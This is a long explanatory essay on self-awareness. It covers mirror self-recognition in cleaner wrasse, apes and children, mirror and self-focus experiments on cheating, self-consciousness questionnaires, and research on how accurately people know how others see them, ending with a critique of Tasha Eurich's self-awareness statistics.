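The most surprising animal to pass the mirror test is the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish. *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* (Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary, 2025) reviews several years of experiments with it. The researchers put a brown mark that resembled a parasite on the throats of 38 fish, where the fish could see it only in a mirror, and 37 of them scraped their throats. None of the ten fish with a blue or green mark did.

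Matching movements cannot explain how the fish responded to photographs, since a photograph does not move. Once used to a mirror, the wrasse attacked photographs of unfamiliar fish but not photographs of themselves. When a picture combined one fish's face with another's body, their response depended on the face, not the body. When a fish saw its own photograph with a brown mark added to the throat, it scraped its own unmarked throat. Kohda and colleagues conclude that the fish has a mental image of its own face, and therefore an awareness of itself that goes beyond its visible movements.

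In *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) marked nine wrasse that had never seen a mirror and then gave them one. Most attacked the reflection at first, but within two hours six had scraped their throats. Like Gallup, Sogawa and colleagues argue from speed. They think this was too fast for the fish to have learned a sense of self from the mirror, so the fish must have had one already.

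Gallup does not accept that any fish recognises itself. According to Kohda and colleagues, he and James Anderson argued in 2020 that there was conclusive evidence of self-recognition only in chimpanzees and, to some degree, orangutans. That was a year after the first report on the wrasse and before the two papers of 2025, but in 2026 Shmuely described Gallup's position in much the same terms.

The wrasse may have learned less than either side supposes. A fish might not attack its own photograph because it has learned from the mirror that the fish it shows is harmless. That would not explain why the fish scrapes its throat, since to do so it must somehow connect the throat it sees in a picture with its own. But it could make that connection without any thought that it would express with "I" if it could talk. If so, a child could perhaps pass the test in the same way.

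### Failing with a concept of oneself

In 2010 Tanya Broesch and her colleagues published results from a simplified mark test given to children in several countries. Parishar and colleagues report that only 2 of the 82 children in rural Kenya passed. The children were 18 months to six years old. FORRT, a project that tracks replications, reports in its entry on *Mirror self‐image reactions before age two* that most of the Canadian and American children touched the mark, while markedly fewer did at the rural sites outside the West.

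A six-year-old who can say that she is hungry and wants to go home is obviously aware of herself. So the Kenyan result reflects a problem with the test, for which researchers have offered several explanations.

Parishar and colleagues mention that the children may have had little experience of mirrors. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since Sogawa and colleagues cite a study of adults in Papua New Guinea who recognised themselves within minutes of first seeing a mirror. Kristen-Antonow and colleagues point to parenting. Children recognise themselves earlier in places such as Greece, where parents spend a lot of time face to face with their babies and playing with objects, than in Cameroon, where parents rely more on holding and touching them. Costa Rican children come in between. Such differences in parenting could explain a delay of some months in toddlers, but hardly a failure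 at five.

It seems more likely that the older children recognised themselves and left the mark alone. They may not have minded it, or been sure they were allowed to wipe off something an adult had put there. An animal has to care about a mark before it will do anything about it, as with the wrasse that ignored blue and green marks. *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror* (Rajala, Reininger and colleagues, 2010) reports the same thing in monkeys with surgical implants on their heads. The monkeys turned to the mirror to groom around the implant, but the two that took the mark test ignored the dye on their faces.

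Adults can also fail to recognise themselves in a mirror. Gallup mentions people born with visual defects who gained normal sight from an operation and at first reacted to their reflection as if it were another person. They had thought about themselves all their lives but did not know how mirrors worked.

Gallup and colleagues report that some people with Alzheimer's disease lose the ability to recognise themselves in mirrors, and that people with schizophrenia may come to respond to their reflection as if it were someone else. They also mention a patient, described by Nora Breen in 1999, who had damage only to the right prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. They take cases of brain damage as support for their view, because patients with frontal damage who have trouble recognising their own faces also have trouble evaluating themselves and remembering their own lives.

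A man who looks in the mirror and says that the stranger there is not him must still think of himself as himself to say so. He is mistaken about whose face he is looking at, rather like the man in Wittgenstein's example who was wrong about whose arm was broken. Similarly, people with face blindness, or prosopagnosia, cannot tell who people are from their faces, and in severe cases this includes their own. Such a person may know that a reflection is hers because it moves when she does, yet fail to find herself in a group photograph, even though she has no doubt about who she is.

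### Babies who practised touching their faces

Lisa Chinn and her colleagues found in 2024 that children pass the mark test earlier if they have practised reaching for their own faces. Such practice should not obviously help if the test measures a child's concept of herself. UT Austin's *First Recognition of Self in the Mirror Is Spurred by Touch* describes how the researchers put small vibrating discs on the foreheads and cheeks of children aged about 14 months, who reached up and touched them. The children then reached for the discs again while facing a mirror. The researchers gave them the ordinary mark test every month until they passed or reached 21 months. Those who had practised passed about two months earlier than usual.

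According to the paper's abstract, which Neuroscience News reprints in *Touch and See*, the children also passed earlier than two comparison groups without this experience. One group was matched with them by age, and the researchers followed the other over the same months. The children's improvement was therefore not simply due to getting older or having been in the laboratory before.

To touch a mark that she can see only in a mirror, a child has to recognise herself and find a place on her face that she cannot see directly. Adults find the place without effort, so this step is easy to overlook. Chinn's result suggests that some 16-month-olds fail the test because they have not yet learned to find the place. Chinn's training was also rather like the rhesus monkeys', since both the children and the monkeys could feel a spot as well as see it.

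Chinn and her colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that human self-awareness itself grows out of actions directed at one's own body. A commentary in the same journal, *Self-recognition* (2024), similarly describes the "perceptual-motor foundations of conceptual self-knowledge". They may be right, but a child who learns to reach for her forehead two months early may not have begun to think about herself any earlier. It would help to know whether the trained children also began to say "me" sooner.

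### Embarrassment and the word "me"

Gallup's supporters can reply that children who pass also change in other ways. Gallup and colleagues say that embarrassment, personal pronouns and memories of one's own life all appear only after a child recognises herself. *Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)* (Vanhooland, Mager and colleagues, 2025) adds pretend play and concern for others to this list. In one study, toddlers who recognised themselves were more likely to help or comfort their mother when she pretended to be upset.

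This is a better argument than the mirror test alone. Embarrassment is especially good evidence, because a child who hides her face when people look at her seems to be thinking of herself as the one they are looking at. If she had only learned to use a mirror to find her nose, it would be odd for her to become shy at the same age.

However, children learn many things between 18 and 24 months, so two abilities that appear at the same age may be unrelated. Gallup and colleagues make this point about another study, which linked mirror recognition to understanding that hidden objects still exist. They say that age "can rarely be ruled out" as the explanation.

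Edison, in a master's thesis at Memorial University of Newfoundland, tested 90 children aged 15 to 23 months and followed another ten, testing them every two weeks. Touching the mark after seeing it in a mirror, using one's name or a pronoun, and picking out one's own photograph developed independently. Vanhooland and colleagues describe a test of whether a child understands that her body can be in the way. She has to push a cart attached to a blanket she is standing on. Children begin to solve this problem at about the same age as they recognise themselves, but the correlation between the two is fairly low. When Vanhooland and colleagues gave apes a similar problem, gorillas did as well as chimpanzees, although only some of the chimpanzees and none of the gorillas showed signs of recognising themselves in a mirror.

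Recognising oneself in a mirror also requires much less than being a person in Locke's sense, who knows that he is the same thinker at different times. Povinelli and colleagues filmed children with a sticker on them and showed them the film three minutes later. Filippetti and Tsakiris report that four-year-olds reached for the sticker in significant numbers, but two- and three-year-olds did not. Younger children may just find video confusing, since they also have trouble using a film to learn about other things in the room.

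A 20-month-old who touches the mark, turns shy and says "me" almost certainly has first-person thought. Each sign has a less interesting explanation. She might be using the mirror to guide her hand, have learned "me" as a set response, or be shy of a strange room. But all three explanations are unlikely to be true of her at once. If she only touches the mark, the evidence is weaker, and how much weaker depends on whether one thinks a wrasse can have first-person thought.

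Failing the mirror test is much weaker evidence about self-awareness than passing it, and in anyone who can talk it is almost no evidence at all. If passing were required for self-awareness, the test would rule out blind people, most of the Kenyan children, and the autistic children who do not recognise themselves in mirrors, as many as 30 per cent in one study that Gallup and colleagues cite. It would also rule out most one-year-olds, and the test cannot settle whether they already think of themselves as themselves. Most adults recognise themselves at once, and psychologists also use mirrors to make adults pay attention to themselves.

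## A student sits a test in front of a mirror: attention turned on oneself

In 1976 the American psychologists Ed Diener and Mark Wallbom gave undergraduates a timed anagram test on which they could easily cheat by continuing after time was up. Some students sat in front of a mirror and listened to a recording of themselves describing what they looked like and what they did for a living. The others had no mirror and heard a stranger's voice. Ross et al. (2011) report that 71 per cent of the students without a mirror cheated, compared with 7 per cent of those with one.

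Diener and Wallbom used the mirror and the tape to make the students pay attention to themselves, not to test whether they could recognise themselves, as psychologists do with toddlers. In experiments like theirs, self-awareness means attending to oneself, a state that ends when the person's attention moves to something else.

The difference between the two groups was very large, but the experiment was small. Çıbık and Sgroi (2021), in *The Effect of Self-Awareness and Competition on Dishonesty*, call it quite modest in size, and the two percentages would fit groups of only fourteen, with one student cheating in one group and ten in the other. The same students both faced the mirror and heard their own voice, so we cannot tell from the result which of the two mattered. A mirror may also make people feel watched, so a student may put his pencil down for fear of being caught, whatever he thinks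 of himself.

### How attention could make someone honest

Diener and Wallbom were testing the theory from Duval and Wicklund's 1972 book. *Objective self-awareness theory* (Silvia and Duval, 2001) describes the theory and how psychologists revised it over the next thirty years.

Duval and Wicklund thought that when people attend to the world around them, they are aware of themselves only as the source of what they perceive and do. They called this subjective self-awareness. Objective self-awareness begins when something, such as a mirror, makes a person the object of his own attention. ("Objective" here does not mean unbiased.)

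Suppose a student is still working after his time is up because he has three anagrams left. He catches sight of himself in the mirror and automatically compares himself with a standard, his idea of how a person ought to behave, which might be that decent people don't cheat. The gap between the standard and what he is doing feels unpleasant. He can get rid of the feeling by putting down his pencil, which closes the gap, or by turning his attention away from himself, which stops the comparison.

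A student without a mirror may have the same standard as one who sits in front of a mirror. If Duval and Wicklund are right, he cheats because his mind is on the anagrams and he doesn't apply the standard to himself.

Moskalenko and Heine tested the idea of escape in 2003, in an experiment that Morin describes. They gave some people false results on an IQ test and others no result, then let them all watch television for up to six minutes. People who thought they had done well watched for about two and a half minutes, those who got no result for about three, and those who thought they had done badly for more than four.

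In the best-known experiment outside the laboratory, published in 1979, Arthur Beaman, Diener and two colleagues had someone greet trick-or-treating children at houses in Seattle, show them a bowl of sweets and tell them to take one each. A hidden observer counted how many they took. Of the 363 children, 28.5 per cent of those without a mirror took more than one, compared with 14.4 per cent of those who faced a large mirror behind the bowl. This effect is much smaller than the one among the students, but more believable.

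### Closing the gap from the other end

Duval and Wicklund expected self-awareness to be unpleasant nearly all the time, since almost everyone falls short of some standard. Psychologists soon dropped this assumption because they found that people who met their standards enjoyed paying attention to themselves.

Duval and Wicklund had also said little about when people would try to improve and when they would avoid thinking about themselves. In 1979 Charles Carver, Michael Scheier and a colleague restated the theory as a feedback loop, rather like a thermostat's. A person checks his behaviour against the standard, adjusts it, checks again, and stops when the two match. He keeps adjusting if he expects to succeed, and otherwise tries to stop thinking about himself.

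Duval and two other colleagues refined this in 1992, finding that self-focused people's effort depended on whether progress seemed fast enough for the size of the problem. They told people that they were either slightly or badly below standard on some ability, and offered them a remedial task that would remove the whole deficit in two hours and ten minutes. Self-focused people with a small deficit worked at the task if they expected steady progress. Those with a large deficit avoided it if they expected the same steady progress, but kept at it if they expected to remove nearly three-quarters of the deficit in the first half-hour.

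A person can also close the gap by lowering the standard, which Carver and Scheier treated as fixed, like the temperature set on a thermostat. Silvia and Duval describe experiments in which people copied out prose and then learned that they had done badly. When the experimenter drew self-focused people's attention to their own performance, they tried harder the second time. When he drew their attention to the standard, they decided it was a poor one, changed it to match their performance, and did not try harder.

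Daniel Batson and his colleagues found something similar with a moral standard in 1999. They asked people to divide two tasks, one with a reward, between themselves and another participant. They told some people that most others thought it morally right to give the other participant the better task, and those in this group who faced a mirror were more likely to do so. Everyone who faced a mirror without hearing this standard kept the better task. Only 25 per cent of them then said that giving it away was the most moral choice, compared with nearly 92 per cent of those who had both the mirror and the standard.

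The mirror seems to make people want their behaviour and their standards to match. They can achieve that by changing either, so the mirror does not always make them behave better. Diener and Wallbom's students knew they were supposed to stop when the time was up, and the children in Seattle had just heard the rule about the sweets.

The theory also gives no way to predict which standard people will apply when they have several. Silvia and Duval give the example of new parents who ask a friend what he thinks of their ugly baby. The friend believes in being honest but also in not embarrassing his friends. Silvia and Duval suggest that he might come to see one standard as less important, but their only evidence was similar findings in other research.

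### Larger tests, with money

Silvia and Duval wrote in 2001 that more than a hundred experiments had shown that self-focus makes people try to meet standards. Later, larger experiments in which people could earn money by behaving badly have had mixed results.

In *Facing yourself*, Falk (2021) offered people money to give another participant a painful electric shock. Fewer accepted when they saw their own face live on the screen than when they saw no video or a neutral one.

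Bašić and Quercia (2020), in *The Influence of Self and Social Image Concerns on Lying*, used the same kind of video to study lying and found no effect of watching oneself. Participants rolled a die in private and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. Honest reports would average 3.5. People who watched a recording of a news presenter averaged 4.70, and people who watched themselves averaged 4.62, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A third group saw live video of another participant, who could see them and the number they reported, but not the die. This group averaged 4.34, so they lied less.

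To check that seeing themselves had turned people's attention inwards, Bašić and Quercia asked some participants to complete sentences with openings such as "I think...". People who had watched themselves wrote about themselves in 46 per cent of the sentences, compared with 43 per cent for those who had watched the presenter. The difference is real but small, and a stronger reminder of oneself might have had a larger effect.

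Their results make it more likely that the students in 1976 behaved well partly because they felt watched. *Self-Awareness and Ethical Behavior in Face and Dignity Cultures* gives this idea some support, but only among Chinese participants. They cheated less when made more aware of their public selves, but not when made more aware of their private selves. Public self-awareness did not reduce cheating among Americans.

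Çıbık and Sgroi ran an experiment with 1,260 people, having published their plan in advance. They asked some participants to write about a time in the past year when they had been dishonest. This made people more honest when they reported how many number puzzles they had solved, but less honest in competitive tasks, for example when part of their pay depended on being in the top half.

This experiment may not have been about self-awareness. A person who has just described a lie he told is thinking about lying as much as about himself. In the journal version, *Saliency, honesty and competition* (2025), the two economists described the work as a study of how thinking about past honesty or dishonesty affects people.

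Reminding people of a standard may not do much on its own either. In a famous experiment, people who had tried to recall the Ten Commandments cheated less afterwards. Bašić and Quercia cite a 2018 project by Verschuere and colleagues in which 25 laboratories repeated the experiment with 5,786 people and did not confirm the effect. Since the experiment did not turn participants' attention to themselves, the new result counts against only part of Duval and Wicklund's theory.

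In 2013 Leila Selimbegović and Armand Chatard reported that people facing a mirror recognised words related to suicide more quickly, perhaps because seeing themselves made them want to escape. Monéger, Chatard and Selimbegović (2020) repeated the experiment with 150 participants in *The Mirror Effect*. They found no such effect in their planned analysis, and it appeared only when they left out extreme observations. They could not show that the effect was absent either, so the original result may have been a fluke or may depend on unidentified conditions.

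Seeing oneself probably changes behaviour in some circumstances, but the fall from 71 to 7 per cent is a poor guide to the size of the effect. A teacher who hung mirrors in an examination hall should not expect a fall nearly that large.

### Asking people how much they think about themselves

A mirror turns people's attention on themselves for a few minutes. To find out how often people attend to themselves in ordinary life, psychologists mostly ask them. Allan Fenigstein, Michael Scheier and Arnold Buss published the first questionnaire for this in 1975. People rate how well 23 statements describe them. Some measure private self-consciousness, such as "I'm always trying to figure myself out". Others measure public self-consciousness, such as "I'm concerned about the way I present myself", and the rest measure social anxiety.

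Passing self-awareness can also be private or public. According to Morin, a small mirror makes people attend to private matters such as their feelings, while a large mirror or an audience makes them attend to how they look to others. If so, the Seattle children, who faced a large mirror, may have been thinking about how they would look taking a fistful of sweets.

In 2001 John Govern and Lisa Marsch designed a questionnaire to measure self-awareness as a passing state. Its nine statements all begin "Right now" and cover a person's inner feelings, appearance and surroundings. Answering it can change the state it measures, because someone who has to say whether he is aware of his feelings right now will turn his attention to them, just as the absent-minded driver in Morin's example might do when his passenger asks about the traffic light.

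Majolo, Gomes and DeCastro (2023), in *Self-Consciousness and Self-Awareness*, note that such scales have not worked well when adapted for other cultures. To find out where people's attention already was, they sent 64 Brazilians four messages a day at random times for a week. Participants recorded themselves describing what they had been experiencing just before they read each message. Their answers had only limited links with their questionnaire scores, the clearest being with a scale of awareness of the present moment. People's general descriptions of themselves may therefore reveal little about where their attention is at a given moment.

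The questionnaire results also puzzled psychologists, because people who attend to themselves a lot seem to know themselves better but are also more distressed. Paul Trapnell and Jennifer Campbell partly solved this puzzle in 1999 by measuring curious and anxious self-attention separately, as reflection and rumination (Sutton, 2016, *Measuring the Effects of Self-Awareness*). On their questionnaire, someone who reflects might agree that he loves analysing why he does things, while someone who ruminates might agree that he often thinks about sides of himself he would rather forget. Reflection is associated with openness to new experience, and rumination with neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions.

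In Sutton's survey of 215 people, those who reflected more and understood themselves better reported more benefits from self-awareness, while those who ruminated reported fewer benefits and more drawbacks. Many of the participants were therapists or trainee therapists, so they had professional reasons to think well of reflection.

### Five questionnaires and 602 people

DaSilveira, DeSouza and Gomes (2015) provide the most useful comparison of these questionnaires in *Self-consciousness concept and assessment in self-report measures*. They gave five of them, with 102 statements in all, to 602 Brazilians whose average age was 25, then calculated the correlations between the scores. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise and fall in perfect step, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one rises exactly as the other falls.

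People who scored high on private self-consciousness also tended to score high on two scales of reflection (correlations of 0.64 and 0.68), but they scored only somewhat higher than others on rumination (0.34). Reflection and rumination were almost unrelated (0.11), so people who enjoy thinking about themselves are hardly more likely than others to brood.

One of the questionnaires also measures insight, or how clearly people feel they understand their own thoughts, feelings and behaviour. A person with little insight might say that his behaviour often puzzles him. Insight had almost no correlation with how much people reflected on themselves (0.06 on one scale and 0.03 on the other), but people who ruminated more reported clearly less of it (−0.52).

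DaSilveira and colleagues looked for statements that people tended to answer in the same way and found four groups. One covered healthy reflection, another brooding and worry about other people's opinions, a third avoidance of one's own thoughts, and the last noticing one's present experience, such as the smells on a walk. The groups clearly separated healthy from unhealthy self-attention. They separated private from public self-attention less clearly, since rumination, which is supposed to be private, correlated most strongly with preoccupation with what others think (0.60).

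These figures come from a convenience sample. The researchers asked people to recruit their acquaintances, and most participants were students or graduates. Insight scores also depend on how well people think they understand themselves. A man who has never wondered about himself might score very high because nothing he does puzzles him, and the questionnaire cannot distinguish him from someone who does understand himself.

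### More attention without more knowledge

Self-focus seemed to make people more accurate about themselves in some experiments from the 1970s. In one, as Morin describes it, Gibbons and colleagues gave people a placebo and led them to expect that it would arouse them. Self-focused people reported fewer symptoms than others, which suggests they noticed that little was happening in their bodies. But Morin also mentions that self-focus may remind people of their standards of honesty. If so, the others may have felt just as little but been less careful in what they reported.

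Other experiments suggest that self-focus can make people's judgements about themselves less reliable. Silvia and Duval describe several in which people heard that they had failed at a task. Self-focused people blamed themselves if they had also heard that they could quickly improve, and blamed something else if they had heard that they could not. What people heard about improving made no difference to the judgements of those who were less self-focused. Someone's chance of improving is weak evidence about why they failed, so the self-focused people seem to have been choosing the more comfortable explanation.

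Silvia and Duval add that the comparison with a standard, which is part of the process Duval and Wicklund named self-awareness, need not be conscious. A person may feel uncomfortable in front of a mirror and look away without knowing that he has just judged himself, or by what standard.

If self-awareness means attention to oneself, practically every adult is self-aware some of the time, but nobody is all the time. Most of the students who cheated in 1976 would probably have behaved better in the room with the mirror, since they were not inherently less self-aware than the others. Everyday situations also affect self-focus. Morin mentions that being the only woman in a group of men increases it, while life in an army, where everyone dresses and behaves alike, reduces it. Only people who can never attend to themselves, such as someone in a lasting coma, permanently lack self-awareness in this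 sense.

The dinner guest who talked over everybody easily meets this criterion. He may have spent the meal attending to the impression he was making, and he might strongly agree that he is concerned about the way he presents himself. He could still go home mistakenly believing that the others had enjoyed his stories.

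## A colleague does not know he is rude: noticing one's effect on others

Imagine an office worker called Colin who writes in a journal every evening about his quarrels with his brother, his fear of wasting his life, and whether he took his job only for the money. He writes honestly, and his friends would recognise the man he describes. He also interrupts people constantly in meetings, but in four years he has never written about this because he doesn't know that he does it.

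Marta, at the next desk, has never kept a journal and would find it dull. When a man with a stammer joined the team, she started pausing longer before answering him. She talks faster with the sales director, who is impatient, and lowers her voice when someone nearby is on the phone. If anyone asked how she adjusts to people, she would say she isn't doing anything in particular.

Colin has plenty of reflective self-awareness, which is deliberate thinking about one's own thoughts, feelings or traits. But he lacks social self-awareness about his interrupting. Social self-awareness means knowing accurately how one affects others and how they see one. Marta seems to have social self-awareness but little of the reflective kind.

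Marta's behaviour does not by itself show social self-awareness, because something simpler could produce it. A person who pauses before answering everybody will suit a colleague with a stammer without having noticed him. General good manners of this kind would not explain why Marta changes from one person to the next, but she might still be attending only to the other people. She might see a man struggling to finish a sentence and wait, without realising that she had contributed to his struggle. To have social self-awareness, she has to know that her quick replies were cutting him off, though she need not dwell on it. Similarly, a driver who brakes more gently after his passenger lurches forward knows that his braking caused the lurch, though he may never put this into words.

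People can pay attention to their effect on others and still be wrong about it. Suppose a training course persuades Colin to think about how he comes across, and he wrongly concludes that colleagues go quiet around him because his intelligence intimidates them.

### Seeing oneself through other people's eyes

The American sociologist Charles Horton Cooley wrote in 1902 of a "looking-glass self". A person imagines how he appears to someone else, imagines what that person thinks of it, and feels proud or mortified as a result. The philosopher George Herbert Mead argued, in lectures published in 1934, that people first become objects to themselves by taking up other people's attitudes towards them. If Cooley and Mead are right, even Colin's private journal depends on what he has learned from others.

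However, Cooley's looking-glass shows Colin only what he imagines other people think. Kenny and DePaulo (1993) point out in *Do People Know How Others View Them?* that sociologists who followed Cooley and Mead assumed people usually imagine this correctly, an assumption the paper sets out to test.

Meta-perception is a person's belief about how another person sees them. Asking Jack what Jill thinks of him and then asking Jill is not enough to test whether such beliefs are accurate. Jack could be right only because he thinks everyone likes him, or because Jill likes everybody. So each person has to meet several others, be rated by all of them, and guess each rating. Researchers can then separate Jill's rating of Jack into how she rates people in general, how people in general rate Jack, and whatever is special about her view of him. They can divide Jack's guess in the same way.

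Kenny and DePaulo combined eight studies of this kind, with 569 people, mostly students. Members of fraternities and sororities ranked one another, strangers went on pretend dates in an imaginary restaurant, and undergraduates interviewed one another as if for a job. For traits such as friendliness and intelligence, the correlation between how people thought others generally saw them and how others did see them averaged 0.51. The average correlation was 0.13 for how one particular person saw them, as distinct from everybody else. For liking, the figures were 0.47 and 0.18.

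So Jack has a fair idea of whether he is popular, but hardly any idea of who especially likes him. People seem to know roughly what their many social selves, as James called them, have in common, but very little about how those selves differ.

Kenny and DePaulo attribute this to how people guess what others think of them. Jack believed that everyone saw him in much the same way, and he did not allow for some people being harsher judges than others. Kenny and DePaulo suggest that he may know that Jill is hard to please and still believe that she is fond of him. His guesses also closely followed his opinion of himself, with a correlation of at least 0.51 in every study that measured it, after correction for measurement error.

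A follower of Cooley could reply that Jack's opinion of himself originally came from other people's reactions. That may be true of his childhood. But if he were still relying on those reactions, he ought to notice that they differ from person to person, and he mostly doesn't.

A person can therefore be right about his effect on others without having noticed it. In two of the studies, others rated socially anxious people somewhat lower, as socially anxious people generally expect. They could have been right by expecting lower ratings from everyone they met. *Meta-Accuracy of Very First Impressions*, a short review, describes another way this can happen. A student called Jane believes that Professor Jones thinks her incompetent, and this belief makes her behave incompetently in front of him. Her belief becomes accurate, although she did not learn it from him.

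Later research suggests that people are more aware of how others see them. According to *Self-, other-, and meta-perceptions of personality*, a study of burnout and well-being at work, people have some insight beyond assuming that others see them as they see themselves. This insight is better for visible traits, such as extraversion, than for less visible ones, such as neuroticism. When researchers compared parents, hometown friends and college friends, people could tell that these groups saw them differently. *ARRMA*, a paper on how pairs of people judge each other, reports that students who knew their suitemates well were aware of how particular suitemates judged their personalities. But time together does not always produce this knowledge. Kenny and DePaulo's eight studies included students who lived in small dormitory groups and had known each other for 14 months on average, and their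 correlation for particular people was only 0.10.

### What other people can see better

In 2010 the psychologist Simine Vazire tested which traits people judge better in themselves and which traits others judge better in them. Students rated themselves and were rated by friends and strangers. Because friends can also be wrong, Vazire compared all the ratings with how the students behaved in the laboratory, where they took intelligence and creativity tests, joined a group discussion and went through a stressful task.

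The students were the best judges of their own anxiety, but their friends were better judges of their intelligence and creativity. Everyone judged the students' talkativeness about equally well. Vazire argued that people have an advantage in judging their own anxiety because it is hard to see from outside, and that they are more easily biased than their friends in judging their own intelligence because it matters a great deal to their opinion of themselves.

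Interrupting is easy to see, and nobody wants to be guilty of it. If Vazire's explanation extends to manners, which she did not test in this study, Colin's colleagues are much better placed than he is to know that he interrupts. He can learn from his journal that he is anxious about his career, but he is unlikely to learn from it that he is rude.

### A T-shirt and a five-minute conversation

Someone who thinks constantly about how he looks to others makes different mistakes. In a 2000 study by Thomas Gilovich, Victoria Medvec and Kenneth Savitsky, students at Cornell University put on a T-shirt with a large picture of the singer Barry Manilow, which most of them found embarrassing. Each then briefly entered a room where other students were sitting. The wearers guessed that about half of the people in the room could name the singer on the shirt, but only about a quarter could. People who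 watched a film of the scene guessed much more accurately, so the wearers' mistake seems to have come from being the one in the shirt. The psychologists called this the spotlight effect.

Colin's case is consistent with the spotlight effect, in which people overestimate what others notice about them. The person wearing the shirt is thinking about it and assumes that everyone else is too. Colin is thinking about his slides, so he would probably overestimate how many colleagues noticed that he misread a figure. He makes no estimate of how many noticed his interruptions, because he isn't thinking about them.

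People also underestimate how much others like them. In *The Liking Gap in Conversations* (Boothby et al., 2018), pairs of strangers talked for five minutes, then went to separate rooms and rated how much they liked their partner and how much they thought their partner liked them. On a seven-point scale, people rated their liking for their partners at 5.82 on average and guessed that their partners' liking for them was 5.17. Each rating a person gave was also one their partner received, so the average liking received was 5.82 too, and people on average guessed too low.

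This first experiment had only 36 participants, but the same gap appeared in the ones that followed. Strangers who talked for as long as they wanted, up to 45 minutes, also thought their partners had enjoyed the conversation less than they had. The gap appeared again at British workshops on talking to strangers, where people rated how interesting they found one another. It lasted for several months among first-year students who shared rooms at Yale. Other researchers have since found it in engineering teams.

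Boothby and her colleagues also asked whether people hide their liking too well for anyone to see. Two assistants watched films of the first conversations and judged how much each person liked the other. Their judgements matched what people had privately reported, so the signs were visible, but the people in the conversations seem to have made little use of them. In a second experiment, people described the moments they thought had shaped their partner's impression of them. These were more negative than the moments that had shaped their own impression of their partner. The researchers conclude that people are too busy criticising their own performance to notice that it is going well.

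Shyness may be part of the explanation. In the first experiment, the shyest third of people liked their partners 1.14 points more than they thought their partners liked them. For the least shy third the difference was 0.25 points, which could be chance. Each third contained only ten people. The differences also do not show that shy people judged their effect on others any worse, because they compare people's guesses with their own liking for their partners, not with what their partners reported. Shy people may also simply have given modest answers. Boothby and her colleagues think the link with shyness counts against this, but shy people might well be the most reluctant to write down that a stranger liked them.

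The liking gap is compatible with the correlation of about 0.5 that Kenny and DePaulo found. A correlation shows whether people who think they are better liked than others really are. It would not change if everyone's guess were half a point lower.

Sprecher (2025), in *Liking gap(s) in getting-acquainted interactions*, combined data from many pairs of strangers meeting for the first time and found the liking gap in each study and under their different conditions. Mein Naturwissenschaftsblog's *First Interactions* (2025), which appears to describe the same research, puts the sample at more than 1,800 young adults.

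Sprecher distinguishes two liking gaps. If Marta likes Colin more than she thinks he likes her, she has a perceived gap, which depends only on her own feelings and beliefs. If Colin likes her more than she thinks, there is an actual gap, and she is mistaken. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports research in which people with low self-esteem or high social anxiety had larger perceived gaps, however much their partners liked them. The supplement to that research, *Evaluating the Psychological and Social Nature of Actual and Perceived Liking Gaps*, found no link between self-esteem and the actual gap. An insecure person may therefore feel less liked than a confident one without being more mistaken.

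*Who Will Be My Friend?* describes a study of children aged 4 to 11, which suggests that the liking gap begins at about five, when children become more aware of how others perceive them. A child has to wonder what others think of him before he can underestimate how much they like him, so this mistake is a sign that social self-awareness has started to develop.

### Ninety-five per cent and ten to fifteen per cent

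Many articles about self-awareness at work quote two figures from Tasha Eurich, an American organisational psychologist and executive coach: about 95 per cent of people think they are self-aware, but only 10 to 15 per cent are. She jokes, as she told Knowledge at Wharton, that on a good day 80 per cent of us are lying to ourselves about whether we are lying to ourselves.

The figures come from a research programme of ten investigations with nearly 5,000 participants, which Eurich (2018) describes in her *Harvard Business Review* article *What Self-Awareness Really Is (and How to Cultivate It)*. She estimates that 10 to 15 per cent of the people her team studied were self-aware. She writes in the article that "most people" believe they are self-aware but does not give the 95 per cent figure, which she quotes in interviews.

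Eurich explained her method most fully on the careers podcast How to be Awesome at Your Job, in the episode *Increasing Confidence by Increasing Self-Awareness with Dr. Tasha Eurich* (2017). The 95 per cent is the share of people who said they were self-aware when the researchers asked them. For the lower figure, her team asked people how clear they were about seven things: their values, passions, aspirations, the surroundings that suit them, their personality, their strengths and weaknesses, and their effect on others. The team then asked someone who knew each person well how clear that person was. The team counted people as self-aware if they passed both tests and "a couple of other things" that Eurich did not describe.

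She also said that researchers have to choose cut-off scores and that her team arrived at its figures this way, but she did not say what the cut-offs were. The result depends heavily on them. Suppose a team sets each cut-off so that a third of people pass, and the two ratings are unrelated. One person in nine, or 11 per cent, will then pass both. If half pass each test, a quarter will pass both. A team could get a figure between 10 and 15 per cent from almost any population by choosing the cut-offs, so the figure is weak evidence of how rare self-awareness is unless the team can justify its cut-offs.

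The second test also does not measure accuracy directly. Colin's best friend, who has heard all about his fears and ambitions, might say that Colin is extremely clear about himself, including his effect on others, if he talks about it confidently enough. MEL Magazine's *Perfect Self-Awareness Is These Two Things* said that only 10 to 15 per cent of people's perceptions of themselves "match up" with someone else's, but by Eurich's own account the friend judged how clear the person was about themselves.

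Subtracting one figure from the other makes little sense, since they come from different questions. Someone who says he is self-aware may mean only that he thinks about his life, which is probably true. *Overcoming the Paradox of Measuring Self‐Awareness Development by Focusing on Outcomes* (2026) points out that asking people to report their own self-awareness works only if they are already accurate about themselves, so it measures the outcomes of becoming more self-aware instead.

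Eurich wrote in 2018 that her team was preparing its results for an academic journal. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, later looked for a peer-reviewed paper describing the full research programme, including how it sampled people and calculated its figures, and found none. Her figures reasonably support the claim that more people call themselves self-aware than their friends would confirm, but they cannot support the claim that seven out of eight people lack self-awareness.

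#### The inner and outer kinds

Eurich divides self-awareness into an internal kind, which is seeing one's own values, reactions and so on clearly, and an external kind, which is understanding how other people see those same things. Colin and Marta roughly illustrate the two. Eurich's team expected people who had one kind to be more likely to have the other, but found no connection. She gave the correlation as 0.0 on another podcast, The Jordan Harbinger Show.

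In her article, she reports only that there is "virtually no relationship". She explains that the team built a questionnaire on the seven topics for people and their acquaintances to fill in, but not how the team calculated a separate score for each kind of self-awareness, or how many people the correlation covers. This matters because if each score is largely noise, the correlation between them will be close to zero even if the two kinds of self-awareness are related.

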